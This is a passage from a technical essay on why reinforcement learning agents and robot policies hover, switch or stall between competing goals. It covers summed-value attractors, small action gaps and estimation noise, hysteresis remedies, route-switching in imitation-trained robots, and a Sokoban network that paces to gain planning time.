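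The effect also appears in the T-shaped maze if reaching either end finishes the episode and a separate learner values each end. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and the reward for the next step counted in full, as in the example above, a step left from the junction is worth 1.472 in total and staying is worth 1.470, so the agent leaves. It keeps walking until it is one square from the left end. A step onto the end is now worth 1, because it gives up the right end for good, while staying is worth $0.95 \times (1 + 0.95^{10})$, or about 1.52, so the agent stops there. Like Miller's rats, it stops short of the goal, but only because taking the reward would mean losing the other target, not because anything at the goal would hurt it. If $\gamma$ were 0.8, staying would be worth only 0.89 and the agent would take the reward.

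### Why a random nudge does not help

Laroche and colleagues compare the attractor with Buridan's ass, a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty, cannot decide whether to eat or drink, and dies. They say ancient philosophers blamed the determinism of the donkey's judgement. If determinism were the only cause, the donkey could survive by choosing at random.

An attractor differs from the tie that stops Buridan's donkey. The donkey values eating and drinking equally, but the agent in the two-goal case prefers staying, which scores 1.8, to either goal, which scores 1. Randomness can break a tie between the two goals, but it cannot make the agent prefer either one to staying.

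In their example with three fruits, Pac-Boy, a character in a simplified Pac-Man game, stands with a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away to the north, east and west. A move towards one fruit takes him further from the other two. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted values of the three fruits add up to $3\gamma^2$, or 2.43, if he pushes against the wall, and $\gamma + 2\gamma^3$, or 2.358, if he moves in any other direction. He therefore pushes against the wall indefinitely.

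Suppose a random move now takes Pac-Boy one step north, right next to a fruit. Eating it is worth 1 plus $2\gamma^4$ for the two fruits that are now further away, or 2.312. Going back south puts him two steps from all three fruits again and is worth 2.43, so he goes back. He eats only if chance moves him north twice in a row. An observer would see him occasionally approach a fruit and then turn back.

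Laroche and colleagues prove that no attractor can exist in a task if, for every advisor, no action is ever worse than losing a turn. This condition can hold when an agent schedules resources for several jobs and each advisor handles one job. It doesn't hold in navigation, where walking towards one goal usually means walking away from another.

They also prove a bound on the discount factor. If the agent can undo every move with another move, no reward is negative, and

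$$\gamma \le \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, then the state is not an attractor. With the four moves of a grid world, the limit is 1/3. For Pac-Boy, Laroche and colleagues relax it to 1/2, because an attractor can only hold him if one of his four actions, such as pushing against a wall, keeps him in place. This leaves at most three directions for the fruits to pull in. Both limits are far below the discount factors that agents often use, such as the 0.95 in Brown and Young's mazes.

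### The Pac-Boy experiment

Laroche and colleagues tested the prediction in an 11-by-11 maze with 76 positions. At the start of each game, every position except Pac-Boy's had a 50% chance of holding a fruit. Eating a fruit gave a reward of 1, and touching either of two randomly moving ghosts gave a reward of -10. The game ended when the last fruit was gone or after 300 steps. Each possible fruit and each ghost had its own advisor. Training lasted for 50 rounds of 20,000 steps, with 80 test games after each round. A perfect player would average 37.5 points.

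With $\gamma = 0.9$, Pac-Boy went straight to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came too close. It was still very good at dodging ghosts, but it scored barely better than a simple baseline, Q-learning with a linear formula for the action values. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the same kind of agent played almost perfectly.

The two agents differed only in the discount factor $\gamma$, so comparing them isolates its effect. The comparison is also evidence against control failure, because an agent that avoids moving ghosts can perceive the maze and steer. Pac-Boy could reach the fruits around it, so its behavior meets the definition of indecision. But the agent was built with dozens of advisors, and the result does not show how common the problem is in other agents.

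The drawback of lowering the discount factor is that distant fruits lose almost all their value. At 0.4, a fruit ten steps away has a value of about 0.0001, compared with 0.35 at 0.9. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the agent with the low discount factor could no longer perceive distant fruits reliably.

### Learning the value of what the agent will actually do

The alternative is to change what each advisor assumes about later moves. Laroche and colleagues compare three assumptions. In *egocentric* planning, the version described so far, an advisor assumes that it will control every later move. In *agnostic* planning, it assumes that later moves will be random. In *empathic* planning, it assumes that they will follow the whole agent's actual policy. The table shows the effect of each assumption with two goals and $\gamma = 0.9$.

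| What each advisor assumes about later moves | Total for staying | Total for taking either goal |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor controls them (egocentric) | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| They are random (agnostic) | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| The whole agent's policy controls them (empathic) | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Under the empathic rule, the agent will take one of the goals on the next step, so only one advisor can expect a reward. Staying only delays that reward, so the agent moves. Laroche and colleagues prove that the method reaches the best possible policy if every advisor sees the whole state of the game. The proof doesn't apply if each advisor sees only a part, as in Pac-Boy, but the method worked in all their experiments. It played almost perfectly at $\gamma = 0.9$, and it did better than the egocentric agent even when the variance of its reward noise was 100 times as large.

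Agnostic planning has no attractors either, but it makes the agent too cautious, because an advisor that assumes random moves near a ghost predicts a collision. In Pac-Boy the agnostic agent rarely ate all the fruit. The paper's commentary on its videos attributes this trouble with the last fruits to the empathic agent, but that appears to be a naming mistake, because the empathic agent scored near the top and the agnostic agent scored lower.

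Laroche and colleagues trace the idea of adding up the values of separate learners to Singh and Cohn in 1998, long before this experiment. They credit two 2003 papers, one by Sprague and Ballard and the other by Russell and Zimdars, with the kind of learning that inspired the empathic method. They say the earlier researchers noticed that summed values could be suboptimal but did not analyse how.

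Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, reached a similar result for agents that combine two skills they already have. They studied stochastic policies, which choose higher-valued actions more often and earn a small bonus for varied choices. The weighted sum of two such skills' action values is always at least as high as the true value for the combined task. It overestimates that value slightly where the skills choose similar actions and by a lot where they disagree. They showed that subtracting a correction based on how far the two policies will diverge over the rest of the episode recovers the true value, though the correction is hard to learn for more than two skills.

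By contrast, another method calculates how much reward each existing policy would collect on the combined task after a given action, and values the action at the highest of those amounts. In the two-goal case, staying is worth 0.9 because either policy would collect one reward a step later, so the agent takes a goal. This method never does worse than the best single policy, but it can miss good combinations.

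An agent with separate learners does not necessarily hover between targets. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of agent that had to keep several internal variables in balance, as an animal balances hunger and thirst. One used a single network, and the other had a separate learner for each variable. The agent with separate learners needed less exploration and experience, and it coped better with conditions outside its training.

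### Does this apply to a single network?

Most trained agents have one network and no advisors. If training gives such a network the correct total reward for situations with several targets, it should not produce attractors. The standard learning rule adds the rewards together before taking the maximum, so staying put in the two-goal case is worth 0.9.

However, the fault lies in the values an agent learns, and a single network can also learn the wrong ones. Laroche and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment, training a network with one output to reproduce the egocentric total for 1,000 positions on a 5-by-5 grid with five fruits. The network had no advisors, and the agent moved to whichever neighbouring square had the highest value. Performance fell steeply as $\gamma$ approached 1, which they attribute to attractors.

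The same experiment suggests why a network might learn such totals without being designed to. The true optimal value is hard to learn because it depends on the order in which the agent collects the fruits, whereas the egocentric total is a plain sum with one term for each fruit. With only 1,000 examples, the network learned the plain sum more easily and played better with it, as long as $\gamma$ was not too high. A network that has seen only one target at a time could plausibly extend its estimates to two targets by adding them. Brown and Young's agents, which trained with one goal object and then met two, would be a natural place to look for this.

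Many agents, including the maze-solving mouse, have networks that turn a score for each action into a probability, rather than acting on values. Adding two sets of scores is equivalent to multiplying the two policies, as Hunt and colleagues note for their own agents. Suppose that one influence alone would make the agent go left with probability 0.6, stay with 0.3 and go right with 0.1, and that another would give the same probabilities with left and right swapped. Averaging their scores gives left and right a probability of 0.31 each and staying 0.38, so staying becomes the most likely action even though neither influence favours it.

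The agent stops only if both influences give staying a fair chance. If each gives its own direction a probability of 0.98 and splits the rest equally between staying and the other direction, averaging their logits gives left and right about 0.48 each and staying about 0.05. The agent then picks a direction almost at random on each step, until it has moved far enough for one pull to dominate. A well-trained maze agent is probably closer to this case, because standing still never helped it in training. That may be one reason the maze studies report no hovering.

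## Can a tie between estimated values keep an agent switching?

As in the T-shaped maze, one step towards either target should break an exact tie between their estimated values. The size of the resulting difference depends on how far away the targets are.

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a reward of 1 at each end, $d$ steps away. Left and right are both worth $\gamma^{d-1}$, with the reward for the very next step counted in full. If the agent steps left, the left end is $d-1$ steps away and the right end $d+1$, so left is now ahead by

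$$\gamma^{d-2} - \gamma^{d}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this lead is about 0.018 at $d = 10$ and 0.0074 at $d = 100$. A lead this small is enough to make a *greedy* agent, which always takes the action with the highest value, walk to the left end, provided its values do not create an attractor.

The correct move's lead over the wrong one stays small all the way to the end, though. With $d = 10$ and the agent five squares left of the middle, carrying on to the left end is worth 0.96 and going back to the right end is worth 0.87. But the agent chooses one move at a time, and after a step right its best option is to turn round again. The step right therefore delays it by only two steps and is worth 0.94. Even on the square next to the left end, the correct move leads by only 0.020.

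### Errors larger than the gap

Trained agents act on estimates of these values, so a small error can change which of two nearly equal actions looks better. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) defines the *action gap* of a state with two actions as the difference between their true values. If each estimate is off by less than half the gap, the greedy action is the right one, and better estimates would not change the choice. If the errors are larger, the agent may pick the wrong action. In the ten-step corridor, half the gap is about 0.009, or less than one percent of the reward. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) points out that unbiased noise is enough to make action selection unstable where the gap is small.

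A frozen agent switches only if the error in its value estimates changes sign between neighbouring squares, so that the estimates favour left in the middle square and right in the square to its left. A deterministic agent without memory then steps between those two squares forever. This switching can happen anywhere in the corridor, because the gap in value between the two moves is about as small near the ends as in the middle. If the network instead overvalues "right" by 0.03 on every square, the agent walks right without switching.

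To illustrate how accurate the estimates must be, suppose each has an independent, normally distributed error. With $d = 10$ and a standard deviation of 0.005, a greedy agent that starts in the middle reaches an end about 97% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it reaches an end about 8% of the time and otherwise gets caught between two squares. At the longer distance of $d = 100$, a standard deviation of 0.005 traps the agent more than 99% of the time. Real networks probably do better, because they tend to give similar estimates for similar inputs, so neighbouring errors often have the same sign.

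Farahmand's main result is that an agent can perform almost perfectly with poor estimates, because choosing the wrong action loses little when the gap is tiny. In his example, a chain of 500 states, the loss in performance shrank much faster during learning than the error in the values. But small losses add up if the agent repeats them. In the ten-step corridor, an agent that steps back and forth between the middle and the next square loses 0.018 on every second step. The discounted losses sum to exactly $\gamma^{d-1}$, or 0.91, the reward's full discounted value. Farahmand's worst-case bound allows for this, since it permits a loss of up to 1.84 when every estimate has an error of 0.0092.

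It is harder to say how often trained agents have estimates this close. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that the greedy action changes in a large fraction of states within a handful of learning updates. Their typical case was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates action values, learning to play Atari games. These changes happen during training, so they are not indecision. But if a few updates can reverse the ranking of two actions, their estimated values were probably close, and the agent keeps the final ranking when training stops.

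### Agents that choose at random

A stochastic policy cannot stay in a two-square trap forever, but it can take a long time to arrive. If a policy is indifferent at every square, it moves left or right with probability 0.5 each and performs a random walk. Let $T(x)$ be the average number of steps it needs to reach either end from a position $x$ squares off centre. One step takes it to $x-1$ or $x+1$, so

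$$T(x) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}T(x-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}T(x+1)$$

with $T = 0$ at both ends. The solution is $T(x) = d^2 - x^2$. From the middle, the agent needs $d^2$ steps on average, which is 100 instead of 10 at $d = 10$ and 10,000 instead of 100 at $d = 100$.

A weak preference for the nearer end shortens the walk a good deal. At $d = 10$, an agent that moves towards the nearer end with probability 0.55 needs about 57 steps on average to reach an end, and one that does so with probability 0.7 needs about 22. An observer who stops the first agent after 30 steps would often see many reversals, even though the agent favours the correct move.

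### Widening the gap

The action gap depends partly on how often the agent acts. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves that as the time between decisions shrinks, the differences between the actions' values shrink in proportion, until the values no longer rank the actions. If the agent crosses the ten-step corridor in steps a tenth as long, with the same discounting per unit of distance, the gap next to the middle falls from 0.018 to 0.0018. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found the same weakness in agents that learn the whole distribution of future rewards instead of the average.

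Frequent decisions can also make switching look worse than it is. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) trained an agent to guide aircraft along a route, with no penalty for issuing instructions. The agent issued an average of 113 instructions per episode and often alternated between left and right. Its only aim was to stay near the centreline, so it was correcting its course rather than choosing between targets.

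Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, changed the learning rule to widen the gap. They illustrate an oddity in the standard rule with an agent that chooses in each round whether to eat cake. Eating gives a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of putting the agent in a bad state permanently, and abstaining gives nothing. They set the numbers so that abstaining is better by a small amount $\epsilon$. But the standard rule computes the value of eating as if the agent will eat once and then always abstain. An agent that misjudges the values by $\epsilon$ may eat every time, which is worse than abstaining by $\epsilon/(1 - \gamma/2)$, or almost $2\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The value of a wrong step in the corridor is likewise computed as if the agent turns round immediately.

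Their first fix values an action as if the agent will repeat it whenever the action leaves it in the same state. They tested this on a simulated bicycle that the agent must balance and ride to a goal one kilometre away. Each step lasts a hundredth of a second, and a successful ride takes 50,000 steps or more. The agent stored values on a coarse grid, with each cell covering 36 degrees of direction to the goal, while a single step typically changed that direction by less than 0.2 degrees. Early in the computation, the standard rule produced policies that circled the goal forever, while the new rule quickly produced policies that reached it. The bicycle has only one goal, so the looping didn't involve competing targets, but it did come from small differences in value between actions and coarse estimates of those values.

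The first fix has no direct effect in the corridor, where every move changes the agent's square. A more general method, *advantage learning*, lowers each action's value at every update by a fraction $\alpha$ of its shortfall from the best action. If the agent computes exactly, this divides the gap by $1 - \alpha$, so $\alpha = 0.9$ turns a gap of 0.018 into 0.18. That would prevent most wrong moves if the errors do not grow as well. It cannot break an exact tie, because the gap there is zero.

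Bellemare and colleagues suggest a further variant, *persistent advantage learning*, for tasks with very short time steps. It favours repeating the last action, which discourages jitter. But repeating an action differs from committing to a target, because an agent heading for one target still has to turn corners.

On 60 Atari games, advantage learning scored reliably better than DQN on 37 and worse on one, and the persistent variant was better on 35 and worse on one. Bellemare and colleagues also found wider gaps between action values along one recorded game of Space Invaders. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, widened the gaps by changing the network. Actions in the same state often have similar values, so the network outputs one number per action, and a final layer adds a multiple of their average to each.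 For example, outputs of 3 and 1 become 7 and 5. The network then learns the shared part faster, and DQN improved overall across 57 Atari games. Neither study reports how often agents changed direction, so both are only indirect evidence about indecision.

### Passing an obstacle on the left or the right

Even an agent with perfect values can switch if it misreads its position. De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw studied *critical points*, from which the agent moves away in opposite directions depending on which side it starts on. A typical case is the line that runs straight at an obstacle, where the agent passes to the left from one side of the line and to the right from the other. Close to the line, a small observation error can flip the choice.

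In one of the two experiments in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a DQN agent to steer a simulated vehicle round an obstacle to a target. The vehicle moves forward at constant speed, and the agent chooses one of five sideways speeds. They then added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the vehicle's sideways position, in a field 3 units wide. A vehicle that started 0.15 units to either side of the centre line passed the obstacle on that side. One that started on the line drove into the obstacle because the agent kept changing sides.

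In the other experiment, an agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts a stochastic policy directly, moved a point around a circle to a target. The critical point lies opposite the target, where the two ways around are equally long. With noise of the same magnitude, a point that started there was still close to the critical point after four seconds, while points that started farther away in either direction reached the target.

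How long noise can hold an agent at a critical point depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, an agent 0.01 to one side of the critical point judges its side correctly 55% of the time, so it tends to drift away. Errors that always point towards the other side could hold it there indefinitely, however small they are. De Priester and colleagues tested only a few starting points in two very simple tasks, so their results show that the failure is possible but are little evidence of how common it is.

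### Remembering the choice

One remedy is *hysteresis*, which makes the agent's switching point depend on what it is already doing. A thermostat uses it when it turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, so small fluctuations around 19 don't switch the heating on or off.

De Priester and colleagues first train an agent as usual and find its critical points. They split the task there into two regions, one for each direction, and extend each region past the dividing line so that the two overlap. They then retrain a separate policy for each region, starting from the original policy. This should take no more training than the first round, since neither policy has to learn opposite actions for nearly identical positions. A single stored bit records which policy is active. It changes only when the agent appears to have left that policy's region, so the agent keeps following the same policy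 in the overlap.

With the same noise as before, the point on the circle now left the critical point and settled at the target, and the vehicle passed the obstacle. In runs that started near the critical points, the direction depended on the initial value of the remembered bit.

De Priester and colleagues say that the overlap must be wider than the expected magnitude of the noise, but that is not quite enough to guarantee that noise can't keep the agent switching. If a reading can be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, two readings of the same position can differ by 0.2, so in the worst case the overlap has to be at least 0.2 wide. The overlap on the circle, about 0.8 radians, easily meets this stricter condition.

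The same reasoning applies to values. Suppose an agent remembers its current target and switches only if the other target's estimated value is higher by more than a margin $m$, and each estimate is wrong by at most $e$. At a true tie, the other target can appear better by at most $2e$, which happens when the agent overestimates it by $e$ and underestimates the current one by $e$. If $m$ is above $2e$, error alone cannot cause a switch at a true tie or away from a target that is truly better. Farahmand's proof depends on the same factor of two. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) also uses it, and counts network drift during training as part of the error.

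A margin makes the agent slower to correct real mistakes. The other target has to be better by more than $m + 2e$, which is slightly over $4e$, before the agent is certain to switch. With $e = 0.01$ in the ten-step corridor, an agent that is committed to the left end but is three squares to the right of the middle will always switch to the right end. If it is only two squares to the right, it may walk all the way back to the left end.

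In practice, any choice of $m$ is a guess, because nobody knows the largest error of a deep network in advance. An ordinary policy without memory also has no current target to compare with, so someone has to add the memory and a list of targets, as de Priester and colleagues did with their two regions.

*Eureka* (2026), a system for scientific discovery that moves between a generic and a specialised arrangement of agents, uses separate thresholds for moving up and moving down because small estimation noise could make it oscillate around a single shared threshold. Howard describes *action flip-flop* in his route planner, whose first step alternates between two nearly equal routes each time it replans, although nothing has changed. His remedies include a temporary mode that settles the tie and replanning less often when there is nothing new to observe.

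### How often do trained agents switch?

The most direct recent measurements come from robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. Their policies do not estimate reward. Every so often, they generate a new short sequence of movements by refining random noise. If the demonstrations passed an obstacle on both sides, one sample of noise may lead left and the next one right. This is a tie between probabilities, and the robot may change sides with each new plan. *IntentVLA* (2026) notes that being able to go either way becomes a problem when the robot's current view does not reveal which way it is already going. Recent images help the robot stay with one plan.

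In *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues at a robotics company counted these switches in a simulated obstacle task. With fresh noise for every plan, 3.969% of consecutive pairs of plans changed sides within the same stage of the course. At that rate, if switches were independent, about a third of runs with ten such pairs would contain at least one. When they trained the policy with noise that carried over from one plan to the next, the rate fell to 3.167%, and successful runs rose from 351 to 379 out of 480. Some of the extra successes may have come from other effects of the smoother noise.

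*Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (2026) gave a robot several candidate points to steer towards. These points move as the robot moves, so the one closest to the goal keeps changing. In one comparison, a hand-written rule with no memory picked the closest candidate again at every step and switched 55 times, while a trained policy with the same candidates switched 10 times. Their paths were almost equally long, at 5.9 and 5.7 metres, but the rule needed 143 steps and the policy 98. In another case, the rule steered the robot into an obstacle.

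Committing to one route can also go wrong. *ElevateHead* (2026) tested imitation policies that choose a route once and keep to it. When a wall that the policies could not see blocked the chosen route, they succeeded in only 33% to 48% of episodes, because recovering required a new decision. Frequent replanning sometimes helped. Two simpler policies went from never succeeding at an obstacle task to always succeeding when they replanned every 2 steps instead of every 10. Howard's tie-settling mode allows for new decisions, since the planner drops its commitment if it detects a safety risk, a much better route or something new.

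## When is going in circles a control failure, and when is it useful?

An agent with only one target and no near-tie to settle can still go back and forth because it lacks the information or memory to do better. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, has a small example.

### One goal and three identical squares

A corridor has three squares in a row, and the goal is just past the last one. The agent starts on the first square. At each step it chooses left or right and receives a reward of −1. Moving left from the first square does nothing. On the middle square the controls are reversed, so "right" moves the agent left and vice versa. All three squares look the same to the agent.

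The quickest way out is right, left, right. But a deterministic agent without memory has to do the same thing on every square. If it always chooses right, it bounces between the first two squares forever, and if it always chooses left, it never leaves the first. The bouncing looks like the two-square trap that errors in value estimates can cause, but better estimates would not help here, because the agent has to give "right" a single value for all three squares.

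A stochastic policy does get out. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing right, and let $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$ be the average number of steps to the goal from each square. Then

$$T_1 = 1 + pT_2 + (1-p)T_1$$
$$T_2 = 1 + pT_1 + (1-p)T_3$$
$$T_3 = 1 + (1-p)T_2$$

and solving these gives

$$T_1 = \frac{4-2p}{p(1-p)}$$

This is smallest when $p^2 - 4p + 2 = 0$, so the best probability is $p = 2 - \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.59. The agent then needs $6 + 4\sqrt{2}$ steps on average, or about 11.7. A fair coin needs exactly 12, so the probability hardly matters as long as it is not extreme. Agents that learn action values often take the highest-valued action except for a small share of random moves. If 10% of moves are random, such an agent either chooses right with probability 0.95 and needs about 44 steps, or chooses right with probability 0.05 and needs about 82.

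An agent with one bit of memory can do better than any of these by remembering its last move and always making the opposite one, which gets it to the goal in three steps.

### How a fully visible game can hide the task

The squares in the corridor look alike by design. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent in an unseen level is in a similar position, even if it can see everything. They imagine a robot that feeds the otters in a zoo. It can find the otters by peeking through windows, which works 95% of the time, or by reading a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it learns to read every map perfectly, so it never peeks. In a new zoo the map still shows where the otters are, but the robot may misread it. In effect, the otters' location is hidden, and the robot doesn't know which of several possible tasks it is in.

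Ghosh and colleagues tested this by turning image recognition into a game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses which of ten labels fits. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1 and leaves the same picture in place, and a correct guess ends the episode. They trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures, with a limit of 20 guesses per picture. Every training picture has one right label, so the best policy in training always gives the same answer to the same picture. When the agent mislabeled a new picture, it repeated the same wrong guess until it reached the limit.

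Two variants performed equally well in training but better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, which works out to about 9 wrong guesses per misread picture instead of 20. The other tried the labels in order from most to least likely, so it could make at most 9 mistakes per picture.

Ghosh and colleagues also worked out that an agent without memory minimises its wrong guesses by choosing each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's chance of being right. If two labels have chances of 0.9 and 0.1, the square roots are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the agent should guess them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. It then needs $0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6$ guesses on average. Guessing with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 takes 2, the same as tossing a coin, while an agent that remembers its wrong guesses needs 1.1.

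Randomness helps only where the agent is uncertain. In another example from the same paper, the agent walks down a tree of left-or-right choices. The goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right, and any other end sends the agent back to the top. A deterministic agent without memory takes the same path every time, so it can succeed in at most one of the two cases. The best memoryless agent tosses a coin at the top and then keeps turning the same way, which takes two attempts on average. If the tree is ten choices deep, an agent that tosses a coin at the top and then takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later choice needs about five attempts on average, while one that tosses a coin at every choice needs 1,024.

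To apply this to games, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies with PPO, each on its own random selection from 200 training levels, and penalised them for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives each action, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. If three policies choose left with probability 0.98 and the fourth chooses right with probability 0.98, the combined policy chooses each direction with probability 0.5. Averaging the four policies would instead give left a probability of 0.74.

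On unseen levels, the combined policy scored higher than ordinary PPO in three games, including Heist, and about the same in a fourth. A version that used the plain average did worse. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, ordinary PPO ended up scoring lower on unseen levels than the random policy it started from. This would be expected if trained agents repeat their mistakes in levels they misread, while a random agent eventually stumbles on the exit. But Ghosh and colleagues reported scores for these games, not the agents' paths, so the looping is an inference.

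### Robots that learned two good routes

A robot that imitates people who passed an obstacle on different sides may switch sides each time it chooses again. If half the demonstrators steer left and half steer right, a network that minimises its squared error instead outputs the average and drives into the obstacle.

*ElevateHead* measured how much averaging hurts performance in a simulated task with 400 demonstrations. With two routes around the obstacle, policies that sampled an action succeeded 72 percentage points more often than a policy that averaged. The difference vanished when the path halfway between the routes also reached the goal, and it shrank to 13 points or less when the starting position partly indicated which route to take. The study's other tasks did not show this pattern, so averaging may be a smaller problem where the robot's surroundings give it more information.

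*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) addresses alternation between routes by having the robot predict a sequence of actions at once, a method known as *action chunking*. The actions in a sequence tend to follow the same route, and the robot carries out several of them before it plans again.

A robot changes sides less often if it draws a direction less often. If it draws left or right with equal probability at each of 40 steps, it changes sides about 20 times. If it draws once every eight steps, it makes five draws and changes sides twice on average. It should change even less in practice, because after eight steps to the left, the left route is usually the obvious one.

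Chi and colleagues illustrated this with a robot that has to push a T-shaped block and can go around it on either side. Their policy went left in some runs and right in others, but stayed on one side within each run. BeT, an earlier method that chooses each action independently from a set of learned clusters, failed to commit to a side. Two other methods mostly favoured one side.

On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 95% of trials, while the best versions of the two methods that had favoured one side succeeded in 20% and 0%. The better of these two got stuck near the block in 8 of 20 trials. Part of the reason may be that people sometimes pause while demonstrating, and a policy that predicts one action at a time can learn to keep a still arm still. Once the robot stops, its observations stop changing, so it never starts again. A policy that predicts a sequence of actions can avoid this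 because the sequence can extend past the end of the pause.

Longer sequences make the robot slower to react, and Chi and colleagues found that carrying out eight steps at a time worked best for most tasks. Failing to switch when the target changes is also common. *DeRail* (2026) changed a robot's instruction halfway through a task and found that policies often carried on with the old one, many of them even when the new instruction was "remain still". *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) points out that queued actions are only part of the explanation, since the arm is already moving and the policy may remember earlier images.

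When the starting position varied a lot, an early version of the choose-once policy in *ElevateHead* committed in only 22% of episodes and, if it replanned at every step, switched routes 1.38 times per episode. A better test of whether the choice was still open raised commitment to 81% and cut switches to 0.35, and success rose from 74% to 91%.

The early version also had a rule against stalling, which drew a new route whenever the arm seemed to have stopped. In a simulated kitchen, the rule fired about four times per episode, because an arm may barely move while it opens a microwave or moves a kettle. After the designer removed this rule and changed the commitment test, the share of episodes in which the robot finished all four jobs rose from 23% to 45%. The designer attributes the gain to removing the rule. A remedy for indecision therefore has to detect more than a lack of movement.

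### Why large robot models stall

Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many of them use only the current image, so they can face the same problem as the agent in the corridor. In one example from *IntentVLA*, a robot holding a slice of bread has to put it either in a skillet or back on a plate, and the image doesn't show which. *IntentVLA* introduces 12 simulated tasks built around such moments. Among moments that looked nearly identical to a vision model, about half called for a different next move.

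A model that used only the current image succeeded in 9.0% of trials on these tasks. Adding the last four images raised this only to 10.4%, but adding four images spread over the last 16 raised it to 28.1%. So memory has to reach back far enough to include the moment that determined the choice. The paper's design, with a separate network for recent images, reached 45.8%.

Other reports describe the stalls without counting them. In *DAM-VLA* (2026), one model folding a scarf stopped at a half-folded shape that looked stable and never resumed. In a two-armed task in *MAAP* (2026), a policy sometimes stalled near its starting pose, where demonstrations continued in different ways depending on each arm's role. This pattern is consistent with unresolved competition between two continuations, but *MAAP* cautions that it does not prove the policy averaged them.

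*CoachSI* (2026) tests more directly whether a stalled robot lacks the skill to go on. Two policies completed single household steps 79% and 86% of the time, but after they stalled in a longer task, 97% of attempts to continue made no progress within 320 timesteps. Replacing the overall instruction with one that named the next step made the policies 4.6 times as likely to complete that step, a gain of 10.5 percentage points. Rewording the original instruction made no clear difference.

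The researchers conclude that the policies had the skill but did not use it, which seems right for some of the stalls. But a 4.6-fold increase that adds 10.5 percentage points is a rise from about 3% to about 13%, so the robot still failed to complete the next step in most cases. It may have failed because it stalled in awkward positions, where its skills are less reliable than from a fresh start.

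A robot may also stand still because its model is slow to run. *When to Switch* (2026) notes that each call to a large model takes a lot of computation, and that action chunking shortens the resulting pauses. An observer who sees only the robot's path could mistake these pauses for hesitation.

### Pacing that buys computation

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a *recurrent* network, which carries information from one step to the next, on 900,000 small levels with four boxes each. The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward by 0.1.

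Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the circling gives the network time to work out a plan. To check, they fitted simple formulas that predict which way each box will move from the network's activations. Editing the activations that the best formula uses changed the agent's moves to match in about half of cases, so the network appears to use this plan.

They recorded 13,702 circles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. The plan's accuracy averaged 51 out of 100 when a circle began, compared with 68 at similar times in other episodes. It then improved by 0.96 points per step during circles and 0.60 otherwise. The faster improvement alone doesn't show that circling helps, since a poor plan has more room to improve.

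The stronger evidence comes from an experiment that gave the network time to compute before it could move. Taufeeque and colleagues showed it the same image for six extra steps at the start of each level and ignored the moves it chose. About 75% of the early circles disappeared, and the success rate rose by 4.7%. In levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

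They also replaced circles with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path it had originally taken after circling for at least 30 steps, which is as long as a typical solution. If the agent had been circling because it was undecided between two routes, it is not obvious why time to compute would substitute for the circling so well.

Finally, Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with an extra action, standing still, that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total number of steps spent on the two stayed roughly constant. The retrained networks solved 60% to 70% of the levels. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a small share of the circles may be accidental. The same network also circles uselessly until time runs out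 once a level has become unsolvable.

Rats show similar-looking behavior when they pause at a junction and look down one arm and then the other before choosing. The pause alone doesn't show that they are working anything out. The Sokoban experiments are more informative because the researchers could supply the computation separately and check whether the pacing stopped.

Pacing of this kind needs memory. The maze-solving mouse has none, so it would compute the same probabilities each time it saw the same image, and it could not use time spent hovering to think.

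### When waiting pays

An agent should wait one more step if

$$\gamma \, \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{later}}] - c > V_{\text{now}}$$

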